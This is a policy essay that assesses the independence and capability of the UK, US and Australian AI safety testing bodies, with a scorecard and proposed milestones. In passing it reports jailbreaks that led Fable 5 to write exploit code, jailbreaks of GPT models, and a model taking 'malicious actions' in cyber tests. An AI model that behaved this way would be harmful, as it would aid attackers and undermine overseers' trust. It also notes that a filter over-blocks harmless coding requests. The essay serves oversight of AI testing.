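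The case of Fable 5, launched on 9 June, shows what a government can do with such powers. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. No British finding had produced such a fast public response.

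It is unclear whether the response was justified. Anthropic tested several older and weaker models and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. If so, officials shut down a model worldwide over a minor weakness. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its account is specific enough for others to check. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so changing a safeguard doesn't necessarily improve it.

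Forkast, a news site, complained that the government then let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 even though the UK institute's findings suggested that GPT-5.6's jailbreaks might be worse than Fable 5's. The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, but the comparison is weak because the institute had warned that its interim results on Fable 5 were not directly comparable with its tests of other models. It had little time for the Fable 5 tests and had to adapt its methods.

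Testing without enforcement powers therefore seems to get individual flaws fixed, while a ban gets a company's full attention. But a government that can ban a model needs good testers even more than one that can't, because it has to know which flaws justify a ban. The evidence for all this is thin and comes mostly from the developers' own documents, which might leave out findings the company ignored.

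### Tests of independence

The simplest test is whether the body publishes findings that a developer would dislike. The UK institute does. It reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak itself, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Notebookcheck reported that the institute found GPT-6 Astra took "a range of malicious actions" during hard cyber tests. After its own failure in July, the institute suspended tests of Mythos and reported itself to the National Cyber Security Centre and the data protection regulator.

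The institute keeps a lot of its research private, so outsiders see only the bad news it chooses to release. They should ask what share of completed evaluations led to a public summary, and why the rest did not. A timid body could raise that share by publishing many mild criticisms, so an auditor with the right clearance should also read the worst unpublished finding and ask who decided to hold it back.

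A second test is whether the body chose its own questions. According to Anthropic's card, the UK institute tested Mythos 5 and the safeguards on Fable 5 "at their discretion". For GPT-5.5, the institute measured its jailbreak against harmful requests that OpenAI had supplied. Using the company's requests is a sensible way to check whether it enforces its own policy, but the company could leave out requests that its safeguards handle badly. A body should report how many of its test questions came from the developer.

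The body should publish the largest supplier's share of cash, model credits, computing and lent staff separately, because a combined total can easily hide dependence on that supplier. The US centre has a particular reason to do this, since Anthropic promised government testers "a significant compute allocation" and technical staff to work alongside them after the dispute over Fable 5, but gave no amounts.

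Edits requested by developers are harder to check from outside. Anthropic's card quotes the UK institute's conclusions on cyber security at length, while OpenAI's card mostly summarises the institute's findings. A journalist can compare either card with the institute's own report, but only an auditor can compare that report with its first draft. The auditor should do so even if the official log shows no requests for changes, because a request made by phone may not be logged.

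The last test is whether the body can continue useful work when a company or government withdraws access. The UK institute faced this in September 2026, when it couldn't test Mythos 5.1 but still had other companies' models to work on. A minister can check this in advance by asking any safety body which results it could deliver next month without help from any developer.

### Audits, inquiries and outside reviews

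Legislators in all three countries have asked about these bodies' access, staffing or publications, but the answers can't show whether a test was any good.

Outside researchers have started to examine developers' reports on their own models. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aimed to judge how transparent and verifiable the cards were, not to test the models. A similar review of the government bodies' own reports would be inexpensive and useful.

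It is unclear whether a national audit office has examined the quality of testing at any of the three bodies. An auditor would need only a few AI experts to do this. Two outside evaluators with security clearance could repeat five tests chosen at random, read the transcripts and check whether they support the published conclusions.

### A scorecard for the three bodies

"Unknown" in the table means that public evidence doesn't settle the point, and it shouldn't count as a failure.

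| Measure | UK institute | US centre | Australian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled technical posts | More than 100 | Unknown; total staff less than a third of the UK's, according to Transformer | Unknown |
| Secure computing | Extensive, but controls failed in July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Models tested | More than 30 by the end of 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; number of models unknown | Some, with partners; number unknown |
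| Days from access to report | About 7 for Kimi K3; unknown for Mythos | About 7 for Kimi K3; unknown for American models | Unknown |
| Results others can repeat | Partly; tools are free, but the riskiest tasks are secret | Partly, through joint and public tests | Unknown |
| Flaws the developer had missed | Probably, in GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safeguards changed | Yes, at OpenAI | Tested Fable 5's new filter; its influence is unknown | Unknown |
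| Decisions informed | Yes; the prime minister and the national cyber agency used its findings | Marginal in the decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Unknown |
| Adverse findings published | Yes, including on American models and on itself | On Chinese models; halted for American ones | Unknown |
| Tests the developer did not suggest | Yes for Mythos 5; partly for GPT-5.5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Largest supplier's share | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
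| Edits requested and accepted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Work that continues without early access | Yes | Yes, on open-weight models | Unknown |
| Outside audit of test quality | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The UK institute has the strongest public evidence of capability, and good but incomplete evidence of independence from developers. The US centre may well be nearly as skilled for its size, but it can't prove this while its results on American models stay private. The Australian institute got its first permanent head only in May 2026, so its column mostly reflects how new it is. All three could fill in the rows on suppliers and edits from their own records within days, so a refusal would give outsiders a reason to worry.

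### Milestones for a new body

The milestones below are the author's proposal, not an official standard. They count from the day the permanent head starts work, because a government can announce a body months before anyone is there to run it.

| Time | Evidence of ability | Evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Half of the planned technical posts filled; one published test repeated on an open-weight model, with a result that an outsider can reproduce | A public rule on who decides what to publish; a public list of agreements and gifts |
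| 12 months | One original test that a partner wants to use; a full evaluation within ten working days of an open-weight model's release; an outside attempt to break into the test environment | At least one full report, including anything unfavourable to the developer; a public log of requested edits; each main supplier's share of computing and credits |
| 24 months | One unreleased model tested; one flaw that was not on the developer's sealed list; one fix retested | An outside audit of randomly chosen tests; two weeks of normal testing without any developer's help; one decision that officials can show they changed because of a finding |

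A body could miss the target for testing an unreleased model because a developer or a foreign government refused access. It should then publish the refusal and run the same tests on the day the model becomes available. Staff could be tempted to exaggerate a trivial flaw to meet the target for finding a new one, so the auditor should judge whether the flaw would matter to a real attacker.

Ministers should find out why a body missed a milestone before they cut its budget or replace its head. If posts are still empty after six months, the body usually needs to hire faster or pay more. If the tests are finished but the reports are still waiting for approval after a year, the problem is probably in the minister's own department.
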